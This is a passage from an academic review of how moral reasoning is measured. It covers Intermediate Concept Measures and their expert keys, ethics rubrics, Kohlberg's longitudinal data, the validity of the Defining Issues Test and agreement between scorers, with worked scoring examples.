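An ICM opens with a story in which an intermediate concept is at stake. In one from the University of Alabama's *Army Officer Reasoning* (2016), a test for British officers, enemy soldiers have captured two men from Major Smith's company and will probably torture and kill them. Smith's company has a prisoner who knows where the men are but will not tell. The sergeant major asks for five minutes alone with the prisoner. The nearest trained interrogators are three hours away.

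Respondents rate nine things Smith could do, from ignoring the interrogation to supervising it himself so that it follows proper procedure, and choose the three best and three worst. Then they do the same with sixteen reasons Smith might have in mind. One is that the prisoner has rights, and another is that Smith could lose his command if headquarters found out. Both reasons count against torture, but an officer who gives only the second is thinking about his career, which is why respondents judge actions and reasons separately.

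The options have to be believable, or respondents can find the right answers by eliminating silly ones. *Measuring Moral Judgments from a Neo-Kohlbergian Perspective* (Thoma, 2014) describes how Thoma's group wrote a version for adolescents. The group took concepts such as honesty, courage and self-discipline from the lists used in character education. Fifty high school students wrote true-to-life stories about these concepts, which the group combined into dilemmas. Another 74 students rated how realistic the dilemmas were and suggested what the main character could do and why. Twenty more students checked whether the resulting options were plausible. The group kept seven stories and let the number of options vary, because making the shorter lists longer would have meant adding far-fetched options.

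#### The expert key

Experts then label each option acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. The labels are deliberately rough. Thoma reports that professionals find it very hard to agree on the single best response to a dilemma but agree surprisingly well on which responses are acceptable. Finer judgments do seem harder to agree on. In a study of medical ethics by the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues at the University of Birmingham, 15 medical educators scored the reasons for each course of action in six dilemmas from 1 to 6. Their agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, where 1 would mean that everyone ranked the reasons in the same order.

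To build the army key, Arthur and Walker (2021), in *Assessing ethical reasoning among junior British army officers*, started with the key to an American test, which came from 14 senior specialists in military ethics. They added two panels of British lieutenants and captains, 23 officers in all, and compared the three sets of labels. All three panels agreed on 79 per cent of the options. If two panels called an option acceptable and the third called it neutral, Arthur and Walker labelled it acceptable. If both British panels disagreed with the Americans, they used the British label. For the remaining 11 per cent, they went back to the individual panel members' answers and took the majority view. They labelled the few options that were still unresolved as neutral.

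Officers of the same ranks as many of the respondents helped decide what counted as a good answer. This is a sensible way to check that a test suits the British Army, but it means that a high score partly reflects agreement with one's peers.

For the adolescent test, it was less obvious who the experts were. Thoma's group considered parents and teachers but thought they tended to see adolescents in stereotypes, so it chose graduate students in psychology and human development who had taken a course on adolescence. Twenty of them labelled the options. Thoma's group reworked any option on which fewer than 75 per cent agreed, and then another 24 students repeated the labelling. The students may well have understood teenagers better than most people do, but it is less clear that they knew more about honesty than parents or teachers.

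#### A worked example

Roche and colleagues print a complete ICM for pharmacy students. Celine, a pharmacist, is on duty one Sunday when Charlie, a local hospital surgeon, comes in for an angina spray. He had two sprays three weeks ago. When Celine checks his record, he writes himself a new prescription at the counter and adds two packets of a codeine painkiller. The students choose the three best and three worst of twelve actions, then do the same for twelve justifications.

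The student's choices below are invented, as is the key that labels the options. A choice earns a point if it puts an acceptable option among the best or an unacceptable one among the worst, and loses a point if it does the opposite. Neutral options don't affect the score.

| Task | The student's three choices, with their labels | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Best actions | Urge Charlie to see his own doctor (acceptable); explain that his condition may be getting worse (acceptable); supply one of each product (neutral) | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
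| Worst actions | Dispense without discussion (unacceptable); pretend that both products are out of stock (unacceptable); refuse more spray until he has seen a doctor (acceptable) | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Best justifications | A patient who does not understand a risk should be told about it (acceptable); Celine could be struck off (neutral); it is better to bend a little than to have a doctor complain (unacceptable) | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
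| Worst justifications | Her colleagues would disapprove of a refusal (unacceptable); inflexibility upsets regular customers (unacceptable); a patient who has been warned can decide for himself (unacceptable) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

The overall score is a percentage of the points available:

> Score = 100 × (choices that match the key − choices that contradict it) ÷ all choices

In this example, the overall score is 100 × (8 − 2)/12 = 50, and the scores for the four parts are 67, 33, 0 and 100. The student can recognise bad reasons when asked for them but still put a bad one among the best, which is more useful for a teacher to know than the overall score.

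The formula is a simplification, but it fits Arthur and Walker's description of their scoring. Someone who always agrees with the experts scores 100 per cent, neutral choices do not change the score, and someone who persistently calls acceptable options bad and unacceptable options good can score below zero.

Their 242 officers and cadets averaged 65 per cent. They scored 73 per cent at picking out the worst actions, 62 per cent at choosing the best justifications and 60 per cent at choosing the worst. Arthur and Walker conclude that 35 per cent of the responses were inappropriate, but this does not follow if contradictions lose points. A neutral choice earns no point without being inappropriate, and a choice that contradicts the key both fails to earn a point and loses one. By the formula above, an average of 65 means that at most 17.5 per cent of choices contradicted the key.

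The last justification in the table, about a patient who has been properly informed and still insists, shows how a score can depend on who wrote the key. Experts might call it unacceptable if they care most about Charlie's health, or acceptable if they care most about his autonomy. With the same reasoning, the student would score two points lower if experts who put autonomy first had written the key.

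Something like this may have happened in the army study. One dilemma concerns Lieutenant Jacobs, whose best friend, a fellow officer, is having a forbidden relationship with a junior soldier. The average score was only 61 per cent. Arthur and Walker suggest that officers gave too much weight to loyalty to friends, but admit that officers may simply have disagreed with the rule. The score doesn't show which explanation is right. Arthur and Walker intend the test to assess groups, not individuals, which is wise, but a whole group can also disagree with a rule.

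### Comparing written reasons with an expert consensus

Like other recognition measures, the ICM doesn't show whether the student who chose the sentence about informing the patient would have thought of it without seeing it. The Ethics in Health Care Instrument is an attempt to keep the expert standard but have respondents give their own reasons.

Goldie, Schwartz and colleagues (2004), in *Can students' reasons for choosing set answers to ethical vignettes be reliably rated?*, tested a rating method with ten respondents, nine vignettes and seven raters. For each vignette, a respondent chooses one of several set answers and writes a justification. The raters first judge how consistent the justification is with a consensus experts reached beforehand. They then rate the responses that agree with the consensus on two further scales, one for how well the respondent justifies the action and one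 for how well they recognise the values involved.

Suppose a patient in the vignette does not want his wife to know that he has a sexually transmitted infection, and the experts think the doctor should try to persuade him to tell her. One student chooses that answer and writes, "She is at risk, and he should have the chance to tell her himself before anyone considers breaking his confidence." Another chooses the same answer and writes, "It would save me an awkward conversation." An ICM that scored only actions would give both answers the same score, even though only the first student's reason would match the experts' consensus.

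The drawback is that raters have to interpret the reasons, and in this trial they did so inconsistently. Training would not solve a second problem, which is that a student may write a good argument the experts did not consider. A rater who follows the experts' consensus has to mark it down, and if the rater gives credit for it, the score no longer measures agreement with the experts.

### Marking prose with a rubric

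A rubric is a grid that describes what an answer must contain to earn each mark. With a rubric, the scorer doesn't need a list of approved answers and can use the same grid for an essay, an exam answer or a presentation.

Carlin, Rozmus and colleagues (2011), in *The Health Professional Ethics Rubric*, developed one for students of medicine, nursing, dentistry and related subjects at a university in Houston. It has four parts, each marked from 1 (insufficient) to 3 (proficient). In one of their exercises, research students read about an article that a journal has accepted but not yet published. New data from the same laboratory contradict its conclusions. The lead scientist says this does not matter, because the article will soon be in print and will help her career. Here is an invented answer from the point of view of a student who is a co-author:

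> Our article is wrong, and scientists who rely on it will waste time and money. Leaving my name on it would also be dishonest. I could say nothing, ask her to correct it, or report it to the university. I would ask her first, and report it if she refused. Research guidelines make every author responsible for a paper's accuracy.

| Part of the rubric | What earns 3 | Mark for this answer |
|---|---|---|
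| Identifies an ethical issue | Full description of several concerns | 2, for naming two |
| Outlines options | Full description of several options | 2, for listing three without discussing them |
| Personal action | A realistic plan, and ownership of the decision | 3 |
| Professional values | Use of guidelines and values, and an evaluation of what different ethical perspectives would recommend | 2 at most, for using a guideline |

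The total is 9 out of 12. The second mark is debatable because the rubric gives 2 for identifying two options and 3 for fully describing several, and this answer falls between those levels. Carlin and colleagues had the same problem when they marked 277 student answers, and proposed adding another level.

Carlin and colleagues had another difficulty with professional values. Many students could bring guidelines into their arguments, but few weighed alternative perspectives against each other, and the rubric scores both abilities in the same row. They concluded that the two should be separate criteria. The invented answer would come closer to a 3 with two more sentences: "She trained me, and loyalty is a reason to let her correct the paper herself. It is not a reason to keep quiet."

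Carlin and colleagues think a major strength of their rubric is that it favours no particular way of thinking about ethics, whereas they think the DIT favours abstract, impartial reasoning. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant could indeed both get full marks, but the top mark for values goes only to people who see merit in considering several perspectives. A student who says only that one rule settles the matter would lose marks, even if the rule does settle it.

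The rubric also doesn't classify actions as acceptable or unacceptable. A student could score 12 by making a careful case for staying silent, weighing the other views and taking responsibility for the decision. The same student would probably lose points on an ICM, because the experts would have labelled silence unacceptable.

Rubrics can also give credit for things unrelated to moral reasoning. The rubric that Roche and colleagues provide for written answers about the case of Celine and Charlie gives credit for identifying the concepts in the case and linking them to the professional code and the law, but also for online manners and for keeping to 100 words. A total mark would combine the moral reasoning with the manners and the word limit.

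### Mentioning, applying and weighing a concept

The dispute between Celine and Charlie shows why it helps to distinguish three things a person can do with a concept.

*Mentioning* a concept means only bringing it up, as in "This case is about autonomy." *Applying* it means working out what it requires in the case. A student who writes that respect for autonomy obliges Celine to hand over the spray has mentioned the concept but misapplied it, because autonomy gives Charlie the right to refuse treatment, not the right to any medicine he asks for. *Weighing* a concept means deciding how much it counts against another one. For example, Celine might think that phoning Charlie's doctor without permission would protect his health but breach his confidentiality, and that she should not do it while she still has a chance of persuading him to go himself.

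People can be good at one of these and poor at another. In 2011, Roche and colleagues gave the case to pharmacy interns in Ireland who had access to a podcast about four principles of medical ethics (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice). In their written answers, 83 per cent of the interns referred to at least three of the four, which Roche and colleagues took as a sign that they had internalised the material. But when the same year's interns chose the best action from the list, only 52 per cent agreed with the experts' first choice. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since good judges can disagree about the best option, and 82 per cent had the experts' favourite among their top three. Still, the first figure shows only that most interns could mention the principles soon after a course on them.

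*Moral intensity and ethical sensitivity in pre-service therapeutic sciences clinicians* scores two of these tasks separately. Respondents read twelve cases. For each case, they pick the relevant principles from a list of ten that includes confidentiality, honesty and fairness, and then describe in their own words the ethical concerns they see. Picking from a list is even easier than mentioning a concept unprompted, and a respondent who ticked all ten principles would never miss a relevant one. A scorer therefore has to consider wrong choices as well as correct ones.

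The measures differ a good deal in what they pick up:

| Measure | Mentioning | Applying | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons's coding | Counts it | Not graded | Not graded |
| Moral Justification Scale | The test supplies the concepts | Not graded | Not graded |
| Multidimensional Ethics Scale | The test supplies the concepts | Recorded but not graded | Not recorded |
| ICM | The test supplies the concepts | Graded against a key | Affects the choices, but has no score of its own |
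| Ethics in Health Care Instrument | Graded as recognition of values | Graded against a consensus | Graded only where the consensus reason includes it |
| Health Professional Ethics Rubric | Graded | Graded | Needed for the top mark on values |

Carlin and colleagues also describe a rubric from the Association of American Colleges and Universities that comes closest to grading all three separately. It has five parts, including recognising ethical issues, applying principles and evaluating different perspectives, and each gets its own mark from 1 to 4. It is meant for undergraduates in any subject. For research on moral reasoning, separate marks seem more valuable than a single total, which can be the same for someone who lists every relevant concept but never decides between them and someone who names two and thinks hard about both.

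### Why score concepts?

One practical reason is that professional ethics courses mostly teach intermediate concepts. A dental school that spends a term on informed consent needs to know whether its students can now obtain it properly. A test of how they think about law and society is at best indirect evidence of that.

The stronger reason, given by Rest and colleagues, is that a general stage or schema often does not determine what to do in a particular case. In another dilemma from the army test, Captain Metcalf is driving through Mogadishu on a non-urgent supply run when he comes across a badly wounded man who recently gave the army valuable information. An unpredictable crowd surrounds the man, and it could be an ambush. The listed reasons include that Metcalf must follow orders and that his force has an explicit mandate to care for the wounded. Both appeal to established rules, so a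 person who reasons entirely from the Maintaining Norms schema could support either driving on or stopping. To decide, Metcalf needs to understand what he owes to the wounded man and to his own soldiers, and how much risk each duty can justify.

The same officers averaged 74 per cent on the torture dilemma and 53 per cent on Metcalf's. A single level of moral development would not predict this gap. It fits the view that officers learn to apply each concept partly through training, and Arthur and Walker point out that the army trains its people thoroughly against torture. The gap is not conclusive, because the key for Metcalf's dilemma may simply be harder to match.

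The case is weaker when the experts are wrong. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that most of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. An ICM keyed to those doctors' answers would have given a low score to a medical student who thought patients had a right to know. The student could have defended that view with post-conventional reasoning, which a stage-based measure is designed to detect.

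## What raises and lowers people's scores

How far we can trust either kind of score depends partly on what raises and lowers it. Stage theories predict that scores will rise with age and education, that nobody will skip a stage, and that hardly anybody will fall back. They also predict that a person's stage will stay much the same whichever dilemma the interviewer chooses. Concept-based measures don't assume a fixed sequence of development, and their scores should depend more on training than on age.

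### Following the same boys for 20 years

In Kohlberg's first interviews, older boys reasoned at higher stages than younger ones. This did not show that the older boys had once reasoned like the younger ones, so he had to interview the same boys again. According to Crain, his original sample had 72 boys. *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983), by Kohlberg, Colby, Gibbs and others, covers 58 boys over 20 years.

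When scorers applied the final manual, none of the boys skipped a stage, and Crain reports that about 6 per cent showed signs of slipping back. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph of the study's data, shows Stages 1 and 2 declining sharply in early adolescence, Stage 3 rising and then falling, and Stage 4 growing steadily into the twenties. Stage 5 also grew but stayed at a low level throughout.

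Because the interviews were four years apart, the study could easily have missed short relapses. A boy who dropped a stage at 19 and recovered by 21 would look as though he had never moved. The study was more likely to catch skipped stages, because a longer gap gives a boy more time to advance two stages between interviews. None did, so development seems at least to be slow.

Scoring errors can also make a boy's reasoning seem to fall between two interviews when it has not changed. A regression rate of 6 per cent could therefore be entirely due to error. *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, which defends Kohlberg's theory, allows for this by claiming only that reasoning never moves down "within test accuracy limits". That qualification is fair, but it means that the less accurate the test is, the more regression is compatible with the theory.

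A more serious difficulty is that the data looked worse before Kohlberg's team revised the scoring. Boom and colleagues recall that an earlier analysis showed an unexpected dip, which Kohlberg explained by adding a "Stage 4½", a temporary relativism on the way from Stage 4 to Stage 5. He later argued that the dip came from confusing content with structure, and that the new manual made the extra stage unnecessary.

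He may have been right. A scorer who attends only to content might mistake a student who says morality is just a matter of opinion for a Stage 2 egoist, when the student is questioning his society's rules for the first time. But a team that expects scores to rise, and revises its manual after some fall, will probably end up with a manual that produces fewer falls. Taking the criterion judgments from only seven boys doesn't prevent this, because the team already knew how the other boys' scores had changed under the old scoring system.

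A better test would use people whose interviews were not used in the revision. The same defence of the theory cites data from more than 30 societies as evidence that the sequence is the same everywhere, although the highest stage people reach differs between societies. These data can test the sequence only where researchers interviewed the same people more than once. Kohlberg's own study did this, but all its participants were male.

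### Sorting reasons from simplistic to wise

The sorting task that Boom and colleagues gave to Dutch and Russian students tests another part of the theory, the claim that people leave a stage because they have seen what is wrong with it. If that is true, they should recognise the stage's arguments as poor even when they agree with the conclusion. They should find it harder to tell apart arguments above their own stage.

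Participants received sets of nine statements adapted from Kohlberg's manual. In each set, five statements represented the full stages and four represented points halfway between them. One set gave reasons against stealing the drug for Heinz's wife, another gave reasons for stealing it, and a third concerned a promise. The researchers kept the statements in each set roughly equal in length, and the higher-stage statements were not significantly more grammatically complex. Participants sorted each set from the most simplistic to the wisest, whether or not they agreed with the action.

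The table gives the average correlation between a participant's order and Kohlberg's. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Participants | Average age | Average correlation | Order clear up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 Russian pupils | 14 | 0.34 | Stage 3 |
| 93 Russian pupils | 16 | 0.42 | Stage 3 |
| 278 Dutch students | 21 | 0.53 | Stage 4 |
| 275 Dutch students | 23 | 0.59 | Stage 4 |

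The youngest pupils followed Kohlberg's order less closely for statements against the theft (0.25) than for those in favor of it (0.38), so the side a statement supported may have distracted them. Only two of the 749 participants put the stages in the same order in all three sets.

The Russian and Dutch groups differed in country, schooling, and how they did the task (the Dutch used computers, the Russians paper cards), as well as in moral development. But the same relation appears within the groups. Boom and colleagues also gave most participants a multiple-choice test of moral judgment, and scores on it correlated with success at sorting (0.42 among the older group of Dutch students and 0.33 among the youngest Russians). Differences between the countries cannot explain these correlations, although differences in verbal ability might.

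The results provide very little evidence about the top of the sequence, because even the university students did not reliably place Stage 5 above Stage 4. The theory's explanation is that most students have not reached Stage 5 and so cannot see why it is better. If that is true, only people who already reason at Stage 5 could confirm that it belongs above Stage 4, and few people score at Stage 5 in Kohlberg's interview. This matters for the DIT because its P score depends entirely on how highly people rank post-conventional items.

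Evidence from DIT items is mixed too. In 1978 Mark Davison and his colleagues analysed people's ratings of the items and found support for the order of the stages. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated the procedure with 234 people in three age groups, including adults who were more representative of the population than Davison's. They found no clear evidence of the order.

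### Education, teaching and the DIT

Rest's group sees development as gradual, so it did not have to show that nobody skips a stage, but it did have to show that scores rise. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) summarises the evidence from hundreds of studies. It gives some results as effect sizes, which here are the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

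| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| People at different levels of education, from junior high school to PhD | Education accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores |
| College students in their first and final years (about 12 studies, 755 students) | Effect size 0.80 |
| Students before and after teaching based on discussing dilemmas (from a review of over 50 studies) | Effect size 0.41, against 0.09 for comparison groups |
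| DIT scores and tests of how well people understand moral arguments | Correlations in the 0.60s |
| Men and women | Sex accounts for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.80 means that the average final-year student would outscore about 79 per cent of first-year students. That is a large change for four years. The dilemma discussions had about half as large an effect, usually in far less time. The comparison groups gained little, which suggests that taking the test twice does not explain the improvement.

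The figure for education needs more caution. A sample that runs from thirteen-year-olds to people with doctorates covers nearly the full range of education, so education accounts for much more of the variation in scores than it would among university students alone. People who stay in education may also have scored higher to begin with. Studies that follow students through college are stronger evidence because they compare later scores with earlier ones. A ten-year follow-up found significant gains among people who had not gone to college as well as among those who had, so college cannot be the only cause.

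Gilligan complained that Kohlberg's theory penalises people who think in terms of care. If women think this way more than men do, and the DIT penalises it, women should score lower, but they don't. This rules out one kind of bias against women, but it does not show that the test scores care-based thinking fairly, because men who think this way would lose points too.

Of these results, the one for comprehension is the best evidence against the suspicion that respondents choose DIT items for their impressive wording. High scorers tend to understand moral arguments better and to be better at recalling and reconstructing post-conventional ones. Rest and colleagues add that DIT scores predict the expected results even after controlling for verbal ability and general intelligence. Still, the correlation of 0.6 between comprehension and DIT scores leaves nearly two thirds of the variation in one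 unexplained by the other, so some people must understand post-conventional arguments but rank other considerations higher.

### From scores to behaviour

Showing a relation to behaviour is a harder test for any measure of moral reasoning. Rest and colleagues cite a review in which 32 of 47 measures of behaviour had a statistically significant relation to the DIT. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development reports 37 of 47. Either number is far above the two or three expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

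But a count of significant results does not show how strong the relation is. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, puts it at about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in moral behaviour, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. A correlation of that size is useful for comparing groups but would be a poor basis for deciding which of two job applicants is more likely to steal.

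Rest's own theory helps to explain why the figure is not higher. The DIT measures how people judge what would be right, which is only one of the four components of moral action in his account. A person also has to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, want to do what is right more than they want other things, and have the character to carry it through.

Jordan illustrates the first with a man who coordinated recalls at Ford after the company launched the Pinto, a car whose petrol tank could rupture in a rear collision. After looking at photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, he voted not to recall the car. He later wrote that concern for human life had kept him awake at night when he started the job, but that thinking about people's lives had gradually become a detached, unemotional process. He might still have given an excellent answer to the Heinz dilemma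 at any point during this change.

### What should raise a concept score

A concept score can be valid without rising with age. Suppose a 60-year-old dentist trained when dentists told patients what treatment they would have, while a 28-year-old colleague spent a term learning how to obtain informed consent. If the younger dentist scores higher on a test of informed consent, the test may be working as intended. A similar result on Kohlberg's interview would need explaining, because his theory expects moral reasoning to develop with age.

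So researchers have to look for other signs of validity. People who have studied or practised a concept should score higher on it than people who have not, and teaching a concept should raise scores on it. Ideally, those scores should rise more than scores on other concepts, since a general rise might only show that students had become better at taking tests.

Jordan reviews several tests of moral sensitivity, which measure whether people notice the ethical issues in a situation. These tests are concept-based in the sense used here, although they mostly score recognition, not judgment. In the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, dental students observe a conversation between a professional and a patient, take over the professional's role and explain what they would do. Scorers then look for issues such as whether the patient is competent to decide, understands the state of his health and can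 afford the treatment. Third-year students scored significantly higher than first-year students. Faculty members could also distinguish the students' ethical sensitivity from their technical and social skills, which makes it less likely that the test only measures those skills.

Scores on other tests in Jordan's review also rose with teaching. People who had taken a course on multicultural issues and ethics were more likely to notice racial intolerance in a set of videos. Education in media ethics helped people spot ethical issues in news reports. There was a lot of room for improvement, since viewers of a report about a hit-and-run accident identified on average fewer than four of eleven ethical issues.

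The case itself can also raise or lower these scores. Specialists in competitive intelligence (the business of finding out what rivals are doing) were more likely to mention a moral issue when the scenario they were given had more serious consequences. Adding words such as "integrity" and "misrepresentation" made no significant difference. This is reassuring, because scores on a test of moral sensitivity should depend more on how much harm someone might suffer than on vocabulary.

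There is less evidence for the Intermediate Concept Measure. The developer of a prototype for teachers reports that it has respectable statistical properties and concludes that it measures something in the moral domain. Those results are a necessary first step, but a test could achieve them without distinguishing good teachers from bad ones.

The most direct test of the measure took place in 2018 at West Point, the United States Military Academy, where cadets took an army version before and after their compulsory ethics course. Parsons (2021) describes the study in an unpublished conference paper, *Does the ethical training for cadets in their required ethics and philosophy*, and calls it the first to measure intermediate concepts before and after teaching. The course covered ethical theories, especially virtue ethics, and just war theory. Parsons evaluated 97 men and 32 women, whom he and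 two other instructors had taught.

The test's five dilemmas were about torture, a wounded informant, a forbidden relationship with a soldier of lower rank, a friend who deceives a senior officer, and whether to report honestly that a company is not ready for combat. Cadets chose the two best and two worst actions, and the two most and two least important reasons.

The women started with higher scores than the men and improved on all five dilemmas. The men improved only on the torture dilemma and did worse on the other four, although Parsons also describes their results as flat, so the declines were presumably small. The cadets did better on familiar dilemmas than on unfamiliar ones, and Parsons concludes that they could not transfer a concept from one situation to another.

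That last result fits the theory behind the measure quite well. If people learn concepts partly through particular kinds of case, a cadet who understands honesty about cheating in an exam may not see how it applies to a readiness report. The men's improvement on torture, a subject close to just war theory, also fits the theory, although the score on one dilemma out of five could easily have gone up by chance.

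The men may have scored lower on the other dilemmas because the course confused them, because it taught them to defend options the experts had rejected, or because they were tired of the test. There is no way to tell, since Parsons reports no comparison group of cadets who took the test twice without taking the course in between. Such a group would also show whether the women's improvement had anything to do with the teaching. The study shows that ICM scores can move in opposite directions in the same classrooms, but it doesn't show why.

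### The same person, a different dilemma

If a stage is a general structure of thought that people apply to whatever they think about, a person's stage score, unlike their concept score, should not vary much from one dilemma to another.

Two psychologists in Canada tested this in an experiment with 40 people. Each person answered two of Kohlberg's standard dilemmas and two dilemmas about business decisions. Half addressed their answers to a business audience and half to a philosophical one. The researchers scored all the answers with Colby and Kohlberg's manual.

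People reasoned at significantly higher stages about Kohlberg's dilemmas than about the business dilemmas. The audience also mattered, but mainly for one of the business dilemmas. People who addressed a business audience tended to treat it as a question about how business works, as a domain with its own moral order, while those who addressed philosophers treated it as a philosophical problem. Almost everyone gave low-stage answers to the other business dilemma, regardless of audience.

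The same person could give answers that look like different stages on the same day, depending on the audience. Suppose a manager has to decide whether to tell a customer that a cheaper product would suit her just as well. Speaking to salespeople, he might say that customers look after their own interests and so does the company, which looks like Stage 2. Speaking to philosophers, he might ask what rules of disclosure buyers and sellers would both accept, which looks like Stage 5.

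One of the researchers, with other colleagues, also found lower stages on a dilemma about driving while impaired by alcohol. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the lower stages, because most people have more experience deciding how to get home after a party than deciding whether to steal a drug.

A defender of Kohlberg could reply that his interview measures competence, the best reasoning a person can manage, and that people don't always reason at their best. This would explain why scores are lower in business even if each person has a highest stage. But it would also mean that a score from Kohlberg's interview doesn't show how someone will reason at work.

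The experiment suggests this is a practical problem. People who made more selfish choices in the business dilemmas reasoned about those dilemmas at a lower stage, but their stage on Kohlberg's dilemmas was not significantly related to how selfish those choices were. Low-stage reasoning may have led people to selfish choices, or they may have made the selfish choice first and then looked for a justification. That justification would tend to be low-stage, because there are few Stage 5 arguments for something like cheating a customer.

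Rest and colleagues can accommodate these findings more easily because they expect people to use a mixture of schemas and they limit what their theory covers. They distinguish macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and the structure of society, from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face. They consider Kohlbergian theories most useful for macromorality. Offering a friend a lift after three drinks would be mostly micromorality, so we might learn little about it from a DIT score. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test because many real decisions involve both. The coordinator at Ford, for example, was doing his duty within an institution while also deciding about people who might burn to death.

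### Answering as a political radical

In 1983 the British psychologist Nicholas Emler and his colleagues argued that, among adults, moral reasoning and political attitudes are largely the same thing. On their view, a conservative ranks the DIT's Stage 4 items highly because he believes in law and authority, while a radical ranks its post-conventional items highly because she doesn't much trust either, and neither is more developed than the other.

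Their evidence was that people could raise their DIT scores by answering as a political radical would. This is a problem for a developmental test, because low scorers who lacked the post-conventional schema should have trouble picking out the items that express it, much as the Russian pupils had trouble sorting the higher stages. Instead, the low scorers seemed to recognize those items but not choose them when answering for themselves.

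*Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* (Markoulis, 1989) tested the same interpretation in a different political culture. Seventy-five politically active young adults, all students or graduates, completed a measure of moral reasoning once from their own perspective and once from an opposing one. Markoulis took the results as support for Emler.

Rest's group accepts that DIT scores and political attitudes are related, and reports correlations typically between 0.40 and 0.65. It argues that people who move from the Maintaining Norms schema to the Postconventional schema stop supporting authorities unconditionally and start holding them to account, and so often find liberal politics more congenial. On this view, political change is one result of moral development, so the theory predicts a correlation.

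Rest and colleagues argue that neither the left nor the right is always more advanced, since people can criticise both the anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s and the "political correctness" of the 1980s as unjust. They compare moral judgment and political attitudes to height and weight, which are correlated but not the same. They cite a review of more than 20 studies in which DIT scores still predicted the expected results after researchers had controlled for political attitudes. Moral judgment and cultural ideology together predicted up to two thirds of the variation in people's opinions on issues such as abortion, free speech and the rights of people accused of crimes. If the DIT only measured politics, it should have added little to the prediction. In *What does the DIT measure?*, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) replied to another paper that Emler had published with two colleagues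 the year before.

The statistical argument is strong evidence that the DIT measures something besides political attitudes, but it doesn't explain why people can raise their scores by pretending. The comparison with height fails here, because people can't make themselves taller by pretending. The most plausible explanation is that the test measures which considerations people endorse, and that some people understand post-conventional items without endorsing them. A religious conservative who has studied Rawls might be one of them.

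How Rest set the top of the scale gives Emler's objection some further support. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, professionals in political science and philosophy had the highest P scores in early studies, and Rest used them to anchor the upper end of the measure. They also agreed closely about what the characters in the dilemmas should do. The scoring service now counts how often a respondent makes the same choices as these experts and labels the result "Humanitarian/Liberalism". If the highest scorers mostly favour the same actions, their conclusions may be related to their scores, which should not happen in a stage-based measure.

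The link between politics and moral reasoning scores depends on what researchers mean by politics. One meta-analysis of more than 12,000 people found almost no relation between moral reasoning and political orientation (an effect size of −0.07), and a larger one with academic ability (0.24). The correlations that Rest's group reports are many times stronger, perhaps because they include attitudes to authority and civil liberties, which are close to what the DIT items are about. Someone's views on the rights of suspects may therefore predict their score much better than whether they vote for a conservative party. Researchers who use the DIT to compare groups with different views on such questions should measure those views as well.

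## Whether scorers and scoring systems agree

A person's score can change with the dilemma, the audience, the scorer, and the scoring system. Close agreement between two systems also raises a problem if their designers claim to measure different things.

### Agreement between scorers

Researchers report agreement as a percentage or a correlation. The percentage shows how often two scorers gave the same score, or scores within a set distance of each other. The correlation shows whether they put the respondents in the same order.

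Scorers trained in Kohlberg's system agree closely with each other. In *Real-Life Moral Judgment*, Wark (1996) gave 80 students two of Kohlberg's dilemmas and asked them to describe four moral conflicts from their own lives. A second expert scored a quarter of the answers without knowing the first set of scores. On Kohlberg's dilemmas, the two scores were always within a quarter of a stage of each other and had a correlation of 0.97. On the real-life conflicts, which Kohlberg's scoring manual was not written for, the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Kohlberg's team also interviewed some people twice, a few weeks apart, and reported correlations above 0.9 between their first and second scores.

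The percentage of agreement can also be high when the correlation is low. In a smaller study, Wark had two scorers code answers for care and justice. On a dilemma about a professor who expects students to repeat his prejudices in exams, the scorers agreed within the set distance every time, yet the correlation was only 0.22. Nearly all the answers had similar scores, so there was hardly any order for the scorers to agree on. When respondents differ enormously, the correlation can be high even if the percentage is low, because even careless scorers will put most respondents in the right order.

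Some concept-based measures have much lower figures:

| Measure | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kohlberg's interview | Two scorers, two of Kohlberg's dilemmas | Correlation 0.97 |
| Care and justice coding | Two scorers, four real-life conflicts | Correlations 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Ethics in Health Care Instrument | Seven raters, nine vignettes | Reliability 0.39 |
| Health Professional Ethics Rubric | Six raters, five student surveys | Under 80 per cent agreement, then 91 per cent on five new surveys |
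| Moral Justification Scale | The same people about two weeks apart | Correlations 0.61 (care) and 0.69 (justice) |

The 0.39 comes from the trial by Goldie and colleagues, in which raters judged how well students' written reasons matched an expert consensus. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ratings differed only because the answers did. Differences between raters were the largest source of variation that Goldie and colleagues found in total scores over the nine vignettes. They calculated that four raters would make the scores acceptably reliable.

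Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability because one rater's severity partly cancels another's leniency. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.39, the average of four raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.72, by a standard formula. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that all four make, such as undervaluing an argument the experts had not thought of.

The 91 per cent agreement for the rubric is less impressive than it looks. Carlin and colleagues had six people mark five surveys on four criteria, and 109 of the 120 marks agreed. They seem to have counted the marks that matched the most common mark for each criterion. On a three-point scale, six people marking at random would reach about 54 per cent by that method. The six then divided 327 surveys between them, so most students' marks came from only one of them.

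In another exercise, a single reviewer marked 277 answers. To check consistency, the reviewer marked five answers twice, an hour apart, and gave the same mark 80 per cent of the time. A month later the figure for five other answers was 85 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is not very reassuring, because the reviewer could easily have remembered the answers after only an hour.

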